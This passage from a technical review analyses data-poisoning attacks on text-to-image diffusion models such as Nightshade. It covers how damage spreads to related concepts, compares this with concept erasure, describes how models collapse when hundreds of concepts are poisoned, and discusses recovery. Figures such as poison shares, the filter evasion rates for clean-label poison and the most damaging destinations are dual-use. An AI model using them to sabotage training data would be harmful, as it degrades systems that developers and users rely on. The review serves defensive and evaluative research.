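Shan and colleagues introduced their cutoff for related concepts, 4.8 units, to count training data, not to predict damage. A picture of a puppy can teach a model something about dogs even if its caption never uses the word "dog". To include such pictures, they counted the training pairs for each concept together with those for all other concepts within 4.8 units. "Night" appears in 0.22% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, but the share rises to 1.69% when related concepts are included. For "fantasy", it rises only from 0.040% to 0.047%.

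The cutoff comes from distances between synonyms, so it shows roughly how far apart two words for the same thing can be. Damage does not necessarily stop at that distance. The cutoff also lies inside the band from 3 to 6 units, so the published averages cannot show whether anything changes there.

What the cutoff means also depends on the length of the embeddings. If an encoder scaled them to length 1, every pair of words would count as related. For two vectors of length r at a distance d, the cosine similarity is

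1 − d² / (2r²)

With d = 4.8, this gives 0.88 for vectors of length 10 but 0.54 for vectors of length 5. The cutoff may not match the distance bands exactly, because Shan and colleagues measured it with a CLIP text encoder, while SDXL joins the outputs of two encoders.

One experiment suggests that the cutoff is somewhat useful. Shan and colleagues attacked 15 objects with dirty-label poison and compared the success rates with the amount of clean data. Success correlated only weakly with the count for the word itself, but strongly with the count that included related words. Clean pictures of neighbours therefore seem to protect a concept from poisoning. But the sample is small, and evidence that neighbours protect a concept doesn't show that poisoning the concept damages them.

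### Fantasy art and artists' names

Some of Shan and colleagues' examples are hard to explain by embedding distance. After they poisoned "fantasy art" in SDXL with 200 images, the model also got the prompt "a painting by Michael Whelan" wrong. Whelan is a well-known fantasy artist, but the prompt does not mention fantasy. The attack also affected "dragon", although Shan and colleagues say "a dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in the embedding space because one is an object and the other a genre. Paintings in the style of Van Gogh showed little change.

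The effect on a distant concept such as "dragon" doesn't necessarily show that something besides distance matters, because Shan and colleagues give no distances or failure rates for these prompts. "Far apart" could mean 7 units, where about a third of pictures fail anyway.

They also ran a larger test with 195 artists from 28 styles in the WikiArt collection. They poisoned each style, then asked for paintings by its artists without naming the style. After poisoning "cubism", for example, they used the prompt "a painting by Picasso". The table shows the share of wrong images.

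| Model | 100 poison images | 200 poison images | 300 poison images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model trained from scratch | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 81% | 94% | 97% |
| SDXL | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| DeepFloyd | 80% | 96% | 99% |

These rates are nearly as high as those for the poisoned styles themselves. They would contradict the distance rule only if the artists' names were far from the styles, and Shan and colleagues do not give those distances either. If "a painting by Picasso" is within 3 units of "cubism", a rate of 92% roughly fits the bands, but if it is more than 9 units away, distance failed badly as a predictor. Anyone with the text encoder could check by measuring the distances, without training a model.

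Another gap is that the unpoisoned models' failure rate of under 8% covers the listed objects and styles, but not artists' names, which are probably harder. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to identify the artist in pictures from an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, and CLIP was right only 69% of the time for one group of artists. If SDXL also failed 31% of the time before poisoning, the attack with 200 images would have added 61 percentage points instead of more than 84, which would still be severe damage. A fixed failure rate also cannot explain the rise from 77% to 99% as the researchers added poison.

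The captions are a bigger problem, as they were for "puppy". Captions for cubist paintings probably often name the painter, so some of the damage to artists' names may come from direct poisoning.

### Other possible predictors

The artist examples suggest that poisoning one word might damage another because the two occur together in captions. The model may learn from clean captions to link "Picasso" with cubism before the attack, in which case damage to one could bleed through to the other. Poison captions may also name both, but the resulting damage would not be bleed-through because training on those captions would poison both words directly.

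Visual similarity might also predict the spread. Wu and colleagues found that it correctly ranked their few test concepts by damage, but they did not check whether text embeddings would have ranked them differently. The two measures are hard to separate because CLIP's training gave similar embeddings to words that go with similar pictures.

The linear model and the distance bands suggest that the spread also depends on the amount of poison and the amount of clean data for each neighbouring concept. Distance alone can therefore at best rank neighbouring concepts, and cannot predict their failure rates.

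For most pairs of concepts, embedding distance, visual similarity, and co-occurrence in captions give similar predictions. "Husky" is close to "dog" in the embedding space, huskies look like other dogs, and the two words appear together in captions. If damage depended on only one of these properties, it would still correlate with the other two.

### Which concepts suffer when developers erase one?

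More evidence about individual concepts comes from concept erasure, in which a developer changes a trained model so that it can no longer draw something, such as nudity or a particular artist's style.

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 images of each of the 25, and counted how often the correct label was among an image classifier's top five predictions. The most harmed concepts were mostly in the erased concept's own group. For example, erasing "English springer" damaged the other four dog breeds but left most other concepts unchanged.

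This local pattern resembles the distance bands in SDXL, but Bui and colleagues chose the groups by visual confusion rather than by text distance. The classifier included "Clumber spaniel" in its top ten predictions for 315 of 500 pictures of English springers, and "Border collie" for 39.

Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. Distance is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot predict both results. The linear model allows for this asymmetry because the damage it predicts depends on how far the attack moves the poisoned concept, as well as on the overlap between the embeddings.

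The model got worse at drawing two concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), whichever concept the researchers erased, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. Before any erasure, the classifier recognised these two in only about 60% of images, compared with nearly 100% for the others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two sensitive concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", which the original model also drew poorly.

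The scoring could explain part of this. If an erasure lowered the log-odds of a correct picture, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1 for every concept, accuracy would fall from 99% to 97% for a concept that the model draws well, but from 60% to 36% for a weak one. The weak concept would look much more sensitive even though the underlying change was the same. Whatever the cause, an untouched concept's normal failure rate helps predict its damage, and embedding distance does not include that rate.

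The harm to other concepts also depends on the destination. Bui and colleagues tried seven destinations for each erased concept. Turning English springers into Clumber spaniels harmed other concepts less than turning them into something unrelated. Nightshade uses unrelated destinations, which this result suggests do more harm.

In another experiment, Bui and colleagues erased all 25 concepts at once with ESD, a common method based on fine-tuning. They tested the model on 25 concepts similar to the erased ones and 50 unrelated ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 36 points for the similar concepts and 19 points for the unrelated ones, so similarity did predict the average loss, but it predicted the losses of particular groups poorly. Chihuahuas, foxes and other animals similar to the erased dogs lost less than 6 points, while furniture, which counted as unrelated, lost 32. Pianos, guitars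 and other instruments lost 65 points.

### Does the kind of relationship matter?

Amara and colleagues compared kinds of relationship between concepts instead of using a numerical distance. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods, then had CLIP classify pictures of related concepts. Some related concepts looked like the erased one, as a tiger looks like a cat, some were artists with a similar style, and some were the other half of a familiar word pair, such as "lock" and "key". The table shows how many percentage points classification accuracy fell for the related concepts.

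| Erasure method | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19 | 29 | 18 |
| UCE | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Receler | 20 | 46 | 31 |
| MACE | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21 | 42 | 24 |

Accuracy fell most for artists under every method, which fits the damage to artists' names in the poisoning experiments. It fell about as much for word pairs as for similar-looking objects, so concepts that occur together may share damage even if they look different. But some of the word pairs also name things that look alike, such as "cat" and "dog" or "pen" and "pencil". The comparison includes no unrelated concepts, so some of the loss may be a general decline in accuracy. It may also leave out the most fragile concepts, because Amara and colleagues removed any that the models consistently drew badly.

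The UCE method, which edits only the key and value matrices, lowered the score on the word pairs by 2 points, while the Receler method lowered it by 31. Even a perfect measure of how closely two concepts are related could not predict this difference, because the difference depends on how the developer changes the model.

### Similarity inside the denoiser

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured how much neighbouring concepts overlap inside the denoiser. They recorded cross-attention activity halfway through image generation, using many prompts about each concept. They then calculated the share of each concept's recordings that were close to a recording for one of its neighbours. The overlap was 0.89 for "dog", whose neighbours included "puppy" and "labrador", but only 0.27 for "castle".

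When Wang and colleagues erased concepts with STEREO, an aggressive erasure method, their score for how well the neighbours survived fell steadily as overlap increased, from 32.0 for "castle" to 1.8 for "dog". Five concepts would fall in this order by chance only once in 120 times. However, four of the five were animals with overlaps between 0.77 and 0.89, so much of the range of overlap comes from "castle" alone. The measure also predicts only how much an erasure harms the neighbours as a group, not which neighbour suffers most.

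Wang and colleagues also looked for overlap in the text embeddings. They found it for nine of ten concepts in SDXL, which uses CLIP encoders, but for none of the five they tested in FLUX, a newer model, using embeddings from its T5 encoder. Erasing a concept from FLUX still harmed its neighbours selectively, which suggests that damage can spread between concepts without measurable overlap in their text embeddings. Text distance could therefore predict the spread less well in models like FLUX than in SDXL, although Wang and colleagues caution that their comparison does not separate the causes.

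Two other studies suggest that visual similarity matters. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests how soon an erased concept returns when someone fine-tunes the model again. For "golf ball", the method delayed the return longer when the concepts to retain were similar-looking things, such as pearls and eggs, than when they were other sports balls. This happened with only one of two versions of ESD. The test covers one concept and does not measure harm to neighbours. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that many methods harm related concepts because they remove shared visual structure along with the erased concept. Their method takes account of a small set of concepts to keep, and it preserved other concepts better.

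### How erasure differs from poisoning

A developer who erases a concept chooses the training objective and can add terms that protect other concepts, whereas an attacker who posts poisoned images can do neither. However, the clean pairs in Nightshade's training runs probably helped limit the spread, and many erasure methods don't use a similar supply of clean images.

The aims differ as well. Wang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how activity in the denoiser affects the images, that thorough erasure must disturb other concepts by at least

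κ(1 − ε) / L

Here κ is the overlap, ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and L describes how strongly changes in the denoiser's activity can affect the images. The result applies only if the developer also blocks indirect prompts, so that a model with "horse" erased does not draw a horse for "a jockey at the racetrack". Someone who poisons "horse" needs to change only what the model draws for prompts that use the word, so the minimum does not apply to poisoning.

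Erasure can therefore help to identify which concepts are connected, but the size of the harm may be very different after poisoning.

### A test that would compare the predictors

To separate the predictors, researchers would need pairs of concepts for which the predictors give different results, such as golf balls and pearls, which look alike but rarely share a caption, or locks and keys, which share captions but look different. A random sample would contain too few close neighbours. In SDXL, about 18 of 2,000 concepts were within 6 units of the poisoned one, so 100 random words would include about one.

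*I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) proposes a framework for testing erasure in which researchers erase each concept in a set separately, then use each changed model to generate images of the whole set. The paper criticises an earlier study for choosing its test concepts on the assumption that only semantically similar ones would suffer. A poisoning test could use the same kind of grid, with 20 poisoned concepts and 100 test words for each, half of them neighbours by at least one measure and half random.

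For each poisoned concept, the researchers would train one copy of the model on clean pairs plus poison, and a control copy on the same clean pairs plus correct pictures of the concept. The control would show the normal failure rate for every test word, including artists' names. One set of poison captions should name only the poisoned concept and vary the other words, so that the poison and the test prompts do not share a fixed opening. A second set, written as natural captions, would show how much damage comes from naming the neighbours. The researchers should also vary the amount of poison, the destination, and the number of clean pictures of selected neighbours.

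Before training, they would calculate the L2 distance and cosine similarity between the text embeddings, the similarity between images from the unpoisoned model, and the overlap inside the denoiser. They could measure how often two words share a caption with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of captions that contain each word, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. The result is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often.

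With 100 images for each test word, the standard error of a failure rate would be at most 5 percentage points. The analysis should compare changes in log-odds as well as in percentages, so that a concept does not appear unusually sensitive just because the model drew it badly before the poisoning.

The researchers could then fit a formula to the results for 15 poisoned concepts and use it to predict the damage for the other five. Results for the same poisoned concept come from the same models and are not independent, so the researchers should keep them together when dividing the data. If embedding distance alone predicted the new results as well as all the measures combined, the other measures would be unnecessary. If adding visual similarity or shared captions improved the predictions, distance would be only a partial substitute for them. The researchers could also reverse some pairs, so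 that "puppy" is the poisoned concept and "dog" the test word. Distance is the same in both directions, so any difference in damage would show how much asymmetry limits a distance measure. They should also repeat the test on FLUX, where concepts may be connected in the denoiser even if their text embeddings are far apart.

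## What happens when hundreds of concepts are poisoned at once?

A few attacks on different concepts can work in one model at the same time. Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" to produce cats and "fantasy art" to produce impressionism, using 100 Nightshade images for each. A prompt that named both then produced a cat in an impressionist style. But when they attacked hundreds of concepts, the model also failed on prompts that named none of them, and its pictures eventually looked like random noise.

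They reported this general collapse in SDXL and in a model trained from scratch. Ding and colleagues then tested more models and datasets, and measured the damage to unpoisoned concepts separately. Four of their paper's five authors also worked on Nightshade, so it is not an independent check.

The table gives the main results from both papers. All accuracy figures are for untouched concepts. In the rows for Stable Diffusion and the model trained on 150,000 pairs, accuracy is again the share of images with a CLIP score above 0.236. For ImageNet and CIFAR10, two collections of labelled photographs, accuracy is the share of images that a classifier assigned to the right class.

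| Model and type of poison | Poison images per concept | Training pairs | Concepts poisoned | Poison share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, clean-label (Shan and colleagues) | 100 | 100,000 or 50,000 clean, plus poison | 250 | 20% or 33% | CLIP score 0.33 → 0.24; FID 15.0 → 39.6 |
| SDXL, clean-label (Shan and colleagues) | 100 | 100,000 or 50,000 clean, plus poison | 500 | 33% or 50% | CLIP score 0.33 → 0.21; FID 15.0 → 47.4 |
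| Trained from scratch, clean-label (Shan and colleagues) | 100 | 1 million clean, plus poison | 500 | 5% | CLIP score 0.31 → 0.24; FID 17.2 → 36.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, dirty-label (Ding and colleagues) | 40 | 50,000 in all | 500 | 40% | Accuracy 90% → 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, clean-label (Ding and colleagues) | 40 | 50,000 in all | 500 | 40% | Accuracy 90% → 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, dirty-label (Ding and colleagues) | 40 | 50,000 in all | 500 | 40% | Accuracy 91% → 74%, with many single-colour images |
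| SDXL, dirty-label (Ding and colleagues) | 40 | 50,000 in all | 500 | 40% | Accuracy 88% → 47% |
| Trained from scratch, dirty-label (Ding and colleagues) | 40 or 120 | 150,000 in all | 500 | 13% or 40% | Accuracy 76% → 52% |
| ImageNet model, dirty-label (Ding and colleagues) | 50 | 5,000 in all | 100 | 100% | Accuracy 74% → 19% |
| CIFAR10 model, dirty-label (Ding and colleagues) | 3,000 | 50,000 clean, plus poison | 6 | 26% | Accuracy 96% → 68%, with no steady decline |

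Shan and colleagues do not state the poison shares, so the figures for their runs assume that they added the poison to the clean data. Their appendix supports this by describing a fixed number of clean pairs "along with" the poison. If the poison had replaced clean pairs, 500 attacks with 100 images each would have left no clean data in a set of 50,000. Attacking 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 images, which is 20% of the training set (25,000 / 125,000) with the 100,000 clean pairs in the main text and 33% with the 50,000 in the appendix.

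Ding and colleagues kept the total at 50,000 pairs by replacing clean pairs with poisoned ones. At 40 poisoned images per concept, attacking 500 concepts replaced 20,000 clean pairs.

These shares are far higher than in Shan and colleagues' attacks on a single concept. The lowest share for 500 concepts was 5%, in the model trained on a million clean pairs. Even 5% would mean about 30 million poison images in a collection the size of LAION-Aesthetic.

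### SDXL and a model trained from scratch

Shan and colleagues chose nouns at random from the training data and made 100 Nightshade images for each. After training, they generated 20,000 images from COCO captions and calculated the average CLIP score and FID. They also scored AttnGAN (a text-to-image model from 2017) and a program that outputs random noise.

The last two columns put both measures on a common scale, where 0% is the same model without poison and 100% is random noise.

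| Model | Concepts poisoned | CLIP score | FID | Decline towards noise, CLIP score | Decline towards noise, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0% | 0% |
| SDXL | 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 46% | 39% |
| SDXL | 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 69% | 72% |
| SDXL | 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 92% | 94% |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0.31 | 17.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Trained from scratch | 100 | 0.29 | 22.5 | 18% | 16% |
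| Trained from scratch | 250 | 0.27 | 29.3 | 36% | 38% |
| Trained from scratch | 500 | 0.24 | 36.1 | 64% | 59% |
| Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 0.22 | 44.2 | 82% | 84% |
| AttnGAN | – | 0.26 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Random noise | – | 0.20 | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The two measures agree closely, so the decline is unlikely to be an artifact of FID. With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL scored slightly worse than AttnGAN, and with 500 it scored almost as badly as noise. It took about twice as many poisoned concepts to degrade the model trained from scratch by a similar amount.

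The decline was also gradual. Shan and colleagues write in their introduction that 250 attacks leave SDXL unable to generate meaningful images, but in their examples this takes more attacks. Pictures for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", none of which they had attacked, were noticeably worse with 250 poisoned concepts and resembled random noise with 500 to 1,000.

The averages alone do not establish general collapse, because many successful attacks, each with its own bleed-through, would also lower them. Shan and colleagues did not separate captions that mention a poisoned noun or a related word from the rest. "Seashell" is better evidence because it is far from most other concepts in the text-embedding space, but it is only one word.

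### Counting the damage to untouched concepts

Ding and colleagues measured poisoned and unpoisoned concepts separately, whereas the COCO averages combine them. They drew the poisoned concepts at random from the 500 nouns that appear most often in LAION-Aesthetics captions, excluding generic words such as "photo". A second list held 500 other common nouns that they never poisoned. They prompted each model with "a photo of" each noun on both lists and generated five images per noun.

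Each poisoned concept had a randomly chosen destination concept. The dirty-label images came from prompting Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "a photo of" the destination, and were paired with real captions that contained the poisoned word. The clean-label images came from the published Nightshade code. The table shows accuracy on untouched concepts.

| Model | Type of poison | No poison | 100 concepts | 250 concepts | 500 concepts |
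|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Dirty-label | 90% | 66% | 44% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Clean-label | 90% | 72% | 63% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Dirty-label | 91% | 85% | 83% | 74% |
| SDXL | Dirty-label | 88% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Trained from scratch | Dirty-label | 76% | 64% | 54% | 52% |

Accuracy fell in all five series. The worst case was Stable Diffusion 1.5 with dirty-label poison, where two-thirds of the images for unpoisoned concepts failed the test.

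Synonyms alone cannot explain the 34% accuracy. About 22% of the nouns on the second list have a synonym on the first, so ordinary bleed-through probably affected some of them. But if the model had failed on all of those nouns and still scored 90% on the rest, its accuracy would have been about 71%.

Looser relationships are harder to rule out. In the single-concept attacks on SDXL, bleed-through reached words up to 9 units away, and about 70 of the 1,999 other concepts were within that range. If the same proportion held here, a typical untouched noun would have about 17 of the 500 poisoned concepts within 9 units. Ding and colleagues describe two of their examples, "seashell" and "balloon", as unrelated to any poisoned concept, but their cutoff for related concepts is 4.8 units. The tests therefore show severe damage to words that nobody attacked, but most of those words were probably within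 9 units of at least one poisoned concept.

The model drew the poisoned concepts about as accurately as the untouched ones. With 500 dirty-label attacks, accuracy was 37% for the poisoned concepts and 34% for the rest. With 100 clean-label attacks, it was 81% for the poisoned concepts and 72% for the rest. In the single-concept attacks by Ding and colleagues, by contrast, the poisoned concept failed and most others remained usable.

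Each attack was weak, since 40 images are only 0.08% of the training set, and many attacks probably failed to replace the poisoned concept with its destination. The model still got worse, so the damage to untouched concepts did not depend on every attack succeeding.

Poisoning rarer words did about as much damage as poisoning the most common ones. Ding and colleagues repeated the dirty-label attack on 500 nouns ranked roughly 1,500th to 2,000th by frequency, then tested both this model and the one poisoned on common words on nouns ranked 501st to 1,000th. They counted an image as usable if it passed the accuracy test and scored above 6.5 on an automatic measure of visual appeal. After the attack on rarer words, 39% of images were usable, compared with 38% after the attack on common ones.

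### Why clean-label poison did less damage

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still more accurate with 500 clean-label attacks than with 250 dirty-label attacks. This seems to contradict the results for single concepts, where Nightshade needed far fewer images than dirty-label attacks did.

The difference probably comes from the dirty-label images. For the earlier comparison, Shan and colleagues used existing pictures of the destination, which vary a lot. Ding and colleagues generated typical pictures of it, much like those Nightshade uses as targets when it alters images. Their dirty-label poison therefore had one of Nightshade's main advantages without the limit on how much an altered image can differ from the original.

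An attacker still has a reason to prefer clean-label poison, because it is harder for a developer to filter out. Shan and colleagues tested a filter that compares each image with its caption. It caught 89% of the dirty-label images but only 47% of the Nightshade images, and it rejected 10% of clean data in both cases.

The 500-concept attack used 20,000 poison pairs and 30,000 clean ones, so 40% of the data was poison. For dirty-label poison, we estimate that such a filter would leave 2,200 poison pairs and 27,000 clean ones, lowering the poison share to about 8%. For clean-label poison, Ding and colleagues found that removing half of the poison would also remove 21% of the clean data. That would leave 10,000 poison pairs and 23,700 clean ones, so the developer would lose 6,300 clean pairs and still train on data that is about 30% poison.

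### Differences between models

With 100 concepts poisoned, when poison made up 8% of the training pairs, SDXL's accuracy on untouched concepts fell by 32 percentage points. With 500 poisoned, it fell by only 9 more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 declined more evenly under dirty-label poison, losing 24 points by 100 concepts and another 32 by 500. No series has a clear threshold at which the model suddenly fails.

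The share of usable images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell from 89% to 18% with 100 poisoned concepts, and to 12% with 500. Judged only by its accuracy on untouched concepts, which was still 74% with 500 poisoned, it would seem the most resistant model. Ding and colleagues found that many of its pictures were a single block of colour. Some pictures with almost no content can pass the CLIP test, so they added the test of visual appeal. They suspect that the decoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL handle poorly the unusual latents that a damaged denoiser produces.

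The amount of poison used on the model trained from scratch is uncertain. Ding and colleagues write that they used 40 poison images per concept, which would make up 13% of the 150,000 training pairs when they attacked 500 concepts. But their general formula, 0.08% of the training set per concept, gives 120 images per concept, or 40% in total. They also say the poison share was the same as in the smaller training set. The higher figure is more likely, because the average mismatch between images and captions was almost identical in the two sets. With only 13% poison, the larger set would have had a much smaller average mismatch.

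This model's accuracy barely changed between 250 and 500 poisoned concepts, and its share of usable images rose slightly, from 47% to 48%. Its accuracy before poisoning was 76%, lower than that of the others. Training on 150,000 pairs produces a much weaker model than fine-tuning one that has already learned from more than 170 million.

Both papers tested SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts, but they disagree about how badly it failed. Shan and colleagues got images that resembled noise when the poison share was 33% or 50%. Ding and colleagues found that 38% of images were still usable at a share of 40%. Shan's attack used 100 Nightshade images per concept, while Ding's used 40 dirty-label images. The test prompts also differed. Shan and colleagues used COCO captions, which describe whole scenes, while Ding and colleagues used prompts like "a photo of a lemon", which name one object.

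### What the failed images looked like

The published scores show several kinds of failure, although the word "collapse" suggests that nearly every picture becomes meaningless. We can calculate how many images failed in each way from the share that passed each test and the share that passed both. The table gives results with 500 concepts poisoned and combines poisoned and untouched concepts.

| Model and type of poison | Usable | Appealing, but doesn't match the prompt | Matches, but unappealing | Fails both tests |
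|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, dirty-label | 36% | 41% | 0% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, clean-label | 47% | 25% | 9% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, dirty-label | 12% | 17% | 60% | 12% |
| SDXL, dirty-label | 38% | 27% | 9% | 26% |
| Trained from scratch, dirty-label | 48% | 29% | 4% | 19% |

At most 26% of images in any of these runs failed both tests, as we would expect a picture of pure noise to do. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 with dirty-label poison, the most common result was an image that scored well for visual appeal but did not match its prompt. Some of these images may have been good pictures of the wrong thing, and others may have been incoherent in ways that did not lower the automatic score.

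The cross-attention maps suggest that incoherence was common. After an attack on a single concept, the map for the poisoned word still outlined an object, although the wrong one. As Ding and colleagues raised the number of poisoned concepts from 100 to 500, the maps for "seashell" and "balloon" gradually broke up into scattered dots, and the pictures became incoherent. Most of the maps they inspected had this scattered pattern.

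Poisoned and untouched words were affected in the same way. In one example, the attack linked "apple" with hats and did not target "turtle". With 500 concepts poisoned, neither word's map showed an apple, a hat or a turtle, in either the fine-tuned model or the one trained from scratch.

Prompts with two objects failed in a similar way. For "a photo of dog wearing hat", a working model produces one map for "dog" and another for "hat", each marking a different part of the picture. In the damaged model, both maps were scattered dots and looked much alike. The cross-attention layers no longer assigned the two words to different places.

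These maps show the failure but do not prove that it began in the cross-attention layers. If damage elsewhere in the denoiser prevented any object from forming, the maps would also have no object to outline.

### ImageNet and CIFAR10

Ding and colleagues also used two datasets in which each image belongs to a named class, so they could score the results with an ordinary image classifier instead of CLIP.

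For ImageNet, they first trained a model on all 1.2 million images, with captions written by BLIP. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images, 50 from each of 100 randomly chosen classes. To poison a class, they mislabelled all 50 of its images. They tested the results on all 1,000 classes.

| Classes poisoned | Poison share | Accuracy, untouched classes | Accuracy, poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|---|
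| 0 | 0% | 73.5% | – |
| 10 | 10% | 72.4% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 50% | 56.7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

Poisoning ten classes at once ruined those classes but lowered accuracy on the others by only one percentage point. With 50 poisoned classes, the model still drew most untouched classes correctly. Ding and colleagues say the model collapses somewhere above 50 poisoned classes. Their example pictures for two untouched classes, "collie" and "perfume", got worse as the number of poisoned classes rose.

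The final row is weak evidence about poisoning many concepts, because every pair in that training set was mislabelled. The set had no images of the other 900 classes, so nothing in the training helped the model keep them. Wu and colleagues had already found widespread damage from attacking just one concept when they fine-tuned a model only on poisoned data.

The near-zero accuracy on poisoned classes has a similar explanation. Here the researchers replaced all of a poisoned concept's images, whereas in the Stable Diffusion tests the concept could still appear in some clean pairs. Ding and colleagues also note that a classifier is a stricter test than their CLIP threshold of whether an image matches its prompt.

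CIFAR10 has only ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs, and its images measure 32 by 32 pixels. Ding and colleagues trained these models from scratch, using the class names as captions. They kept all 5,000 correct images in each class and added 3,000 mislabelled ones for each class they poisoned.

| Classes poisoned | Poison share | Accuracy, untouched classes | Accuracy, poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|---|
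| 0 | 0% | 96% | – |
| 2 | 11% | 62% | 80% |
| 4 | 19% | 68% | 47% |
| 6 | 26% | 68% | 34% |
| 8 | 32% | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 38% | – | 43% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that this model did not collapse, because accuracy on untouched classes did not keep falling as they poisoned more. They suggest that ten simple labels are easy to learn even when many are wrong. Still, poisoning two classes lowered accuracy on the other eight from 96% to 62%, a worse result than for the two poisoned classes.

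The 87% accuracy on untouched classes when eight classes are poisoned may be a mistake. Combined with 41% on the poisoned classes, it gives an average of 51% for all ten, but the paper reports 45%. If the 41% and 45% are correct, accuracy on the untouched classes was about 60%, in line with the earlier rows. Each average also covers only a few classes, and Ding and colleagues note that some CIFAR10 classes are much harder than others.

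### Repairing a damaged model

Further training on clean data repaired some of the damage. Ding and colleagues started with the copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that they had trained on 500 clean-label attacks. Its accuracy on all 1,000 nouns was 56.6%, compared with 90% for the unpoisoned model.

| Clean pairs in the further training | Accuracy, all concepts | Accuracy, untouched concepts | Accuracy, poisoned concepts |
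|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6% | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% | 65.2% | 66.8% |
| 10,000 | 70.2% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

With 30,000 clean pairs, the model recovered half of its lost accuracy. The first 5,000 pairs added 9 percentage points, and the last 20,000 added 3. The small drop for untouched concepts between 20,000 and 30,000 pairs could easily be due to chance, since each figure comes from 2,500 images.

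Poisoned concepts recovered by 16 points and untouched concepts by 17. By contrast, the effects of a strong attack on one concept had persisted through much longer training on clean pairs, probably because few of those pairs named that concept. When the whole model is damaged, almost any clean pair may help restore what different prompts have in common.

The remaining damage may still be reversible, even though progress was slow after 10,000 pairs. Ding and colleagues stopped at 30,000, and the original model had learned from more than 170 million. They recommend going back to a copy saved before the poisoning instead. A developer who has kept one would have good reason to use it, because general collapse shows up in ordinary test prompts, while a single poisoned concept can go unnoticed until someone asks for it.

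## What could make the whole model fail?

Shan and colleagues suggested that many simultaneous attacks damage coarse features shared by many kinds of images. Pictures of dogs, chairs and teapots all need outlines, shading, and an object that stands out from its background. If poisoning damaged the parts of the denoiser that produce these features, pictures of "seashell" would get worse even though nobody had attacked that word.

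This idea fits the attention maps that broke up into scattered dots, but it leaves open whether the denoiser lost the ability to draw coherent objects or can still draw them but responds wrongly to text. The dirty-label runs support the second possibility. In those runs, Ding and colleagues used ordinary pictures with the wrong captions, and these did more damage than Nightshade's altered images, so flaws in the images themselves are unlikely to be the main cause.

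An empty prompt could help to separate the two possibilities. At each step of generation, Stable Diffusion normally makes one prediction with the user's prompt (ε_c) and another with an empty prompt (ε_∅), then combines them:

ε_final = ε_∅ + s(ε_c − ε_∅)

Ding and colleagues set s, the guidance scale, to 7.5, so an error that affects only ε_c becomes 7.5 times as large in the final prediction. Moderate damage to the model's response to text could therefore produce incoherent pictures. If that is the cause, the damaged model should still produce good pictures from an empty prompt, and its pictures from non-empty prompts should improve at a lower guidance scale. If the coarse visual features are damaged instead, pictures from an empty prompt should be bad too.

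### Matching a graph of texts to a graph of images

Ding and colleagues proposed a more detailed theory about the link between text and images. Real cross-attention has many layers and differs between models, so they modeled it as a simpler problem called supervised graph alignment.

A graph here is a set of points joined by lines. In one graph, each point is the embedding of a text, and the weight of each line measures how similar the two texts it joins are. The other graph represents images in the same way. The task is to find the image that belongs with each text. The training program treats the training pairs as correct matches, whether or not they are.

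Two kinds of information help match texts to images. One is a rough initial measure of how well any image fits any text. If this measure were perfect, no training would be needed, because the best image for a text would be the closest one. The other is the arrangement of points within each graph. If "dog" and "wolf" are close together among the texts, pictures of dogs and wolves should be close together among the images. Both contain errors, which the training pairs help correct.

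Alignment difficulty (AD) measures how much a set of training pairs conflicts with this information. For N pairs, each with an image xᵢ and a text yᵢ, the formula is

AD = (α / N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α) / N²) Σᵢ Σₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

D is the distance between an image and a text, D_img the distance between two images, and D_txt the distance between two texts. Ding and colleagues calculated all three from the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings and scaled them to run from 0 to 1.

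They call the first average, without its weight α, **feature AD**. It is the average distance between an image and its own caption, so it is high when many captions don't fit their images.

**Structure AD** is the second average without its weight, 1 − α. For every combination of two training pairs, it compares the distance between the images with the distance between their captions. It is high when similar captions go with very different images, or similar images with very different captions.

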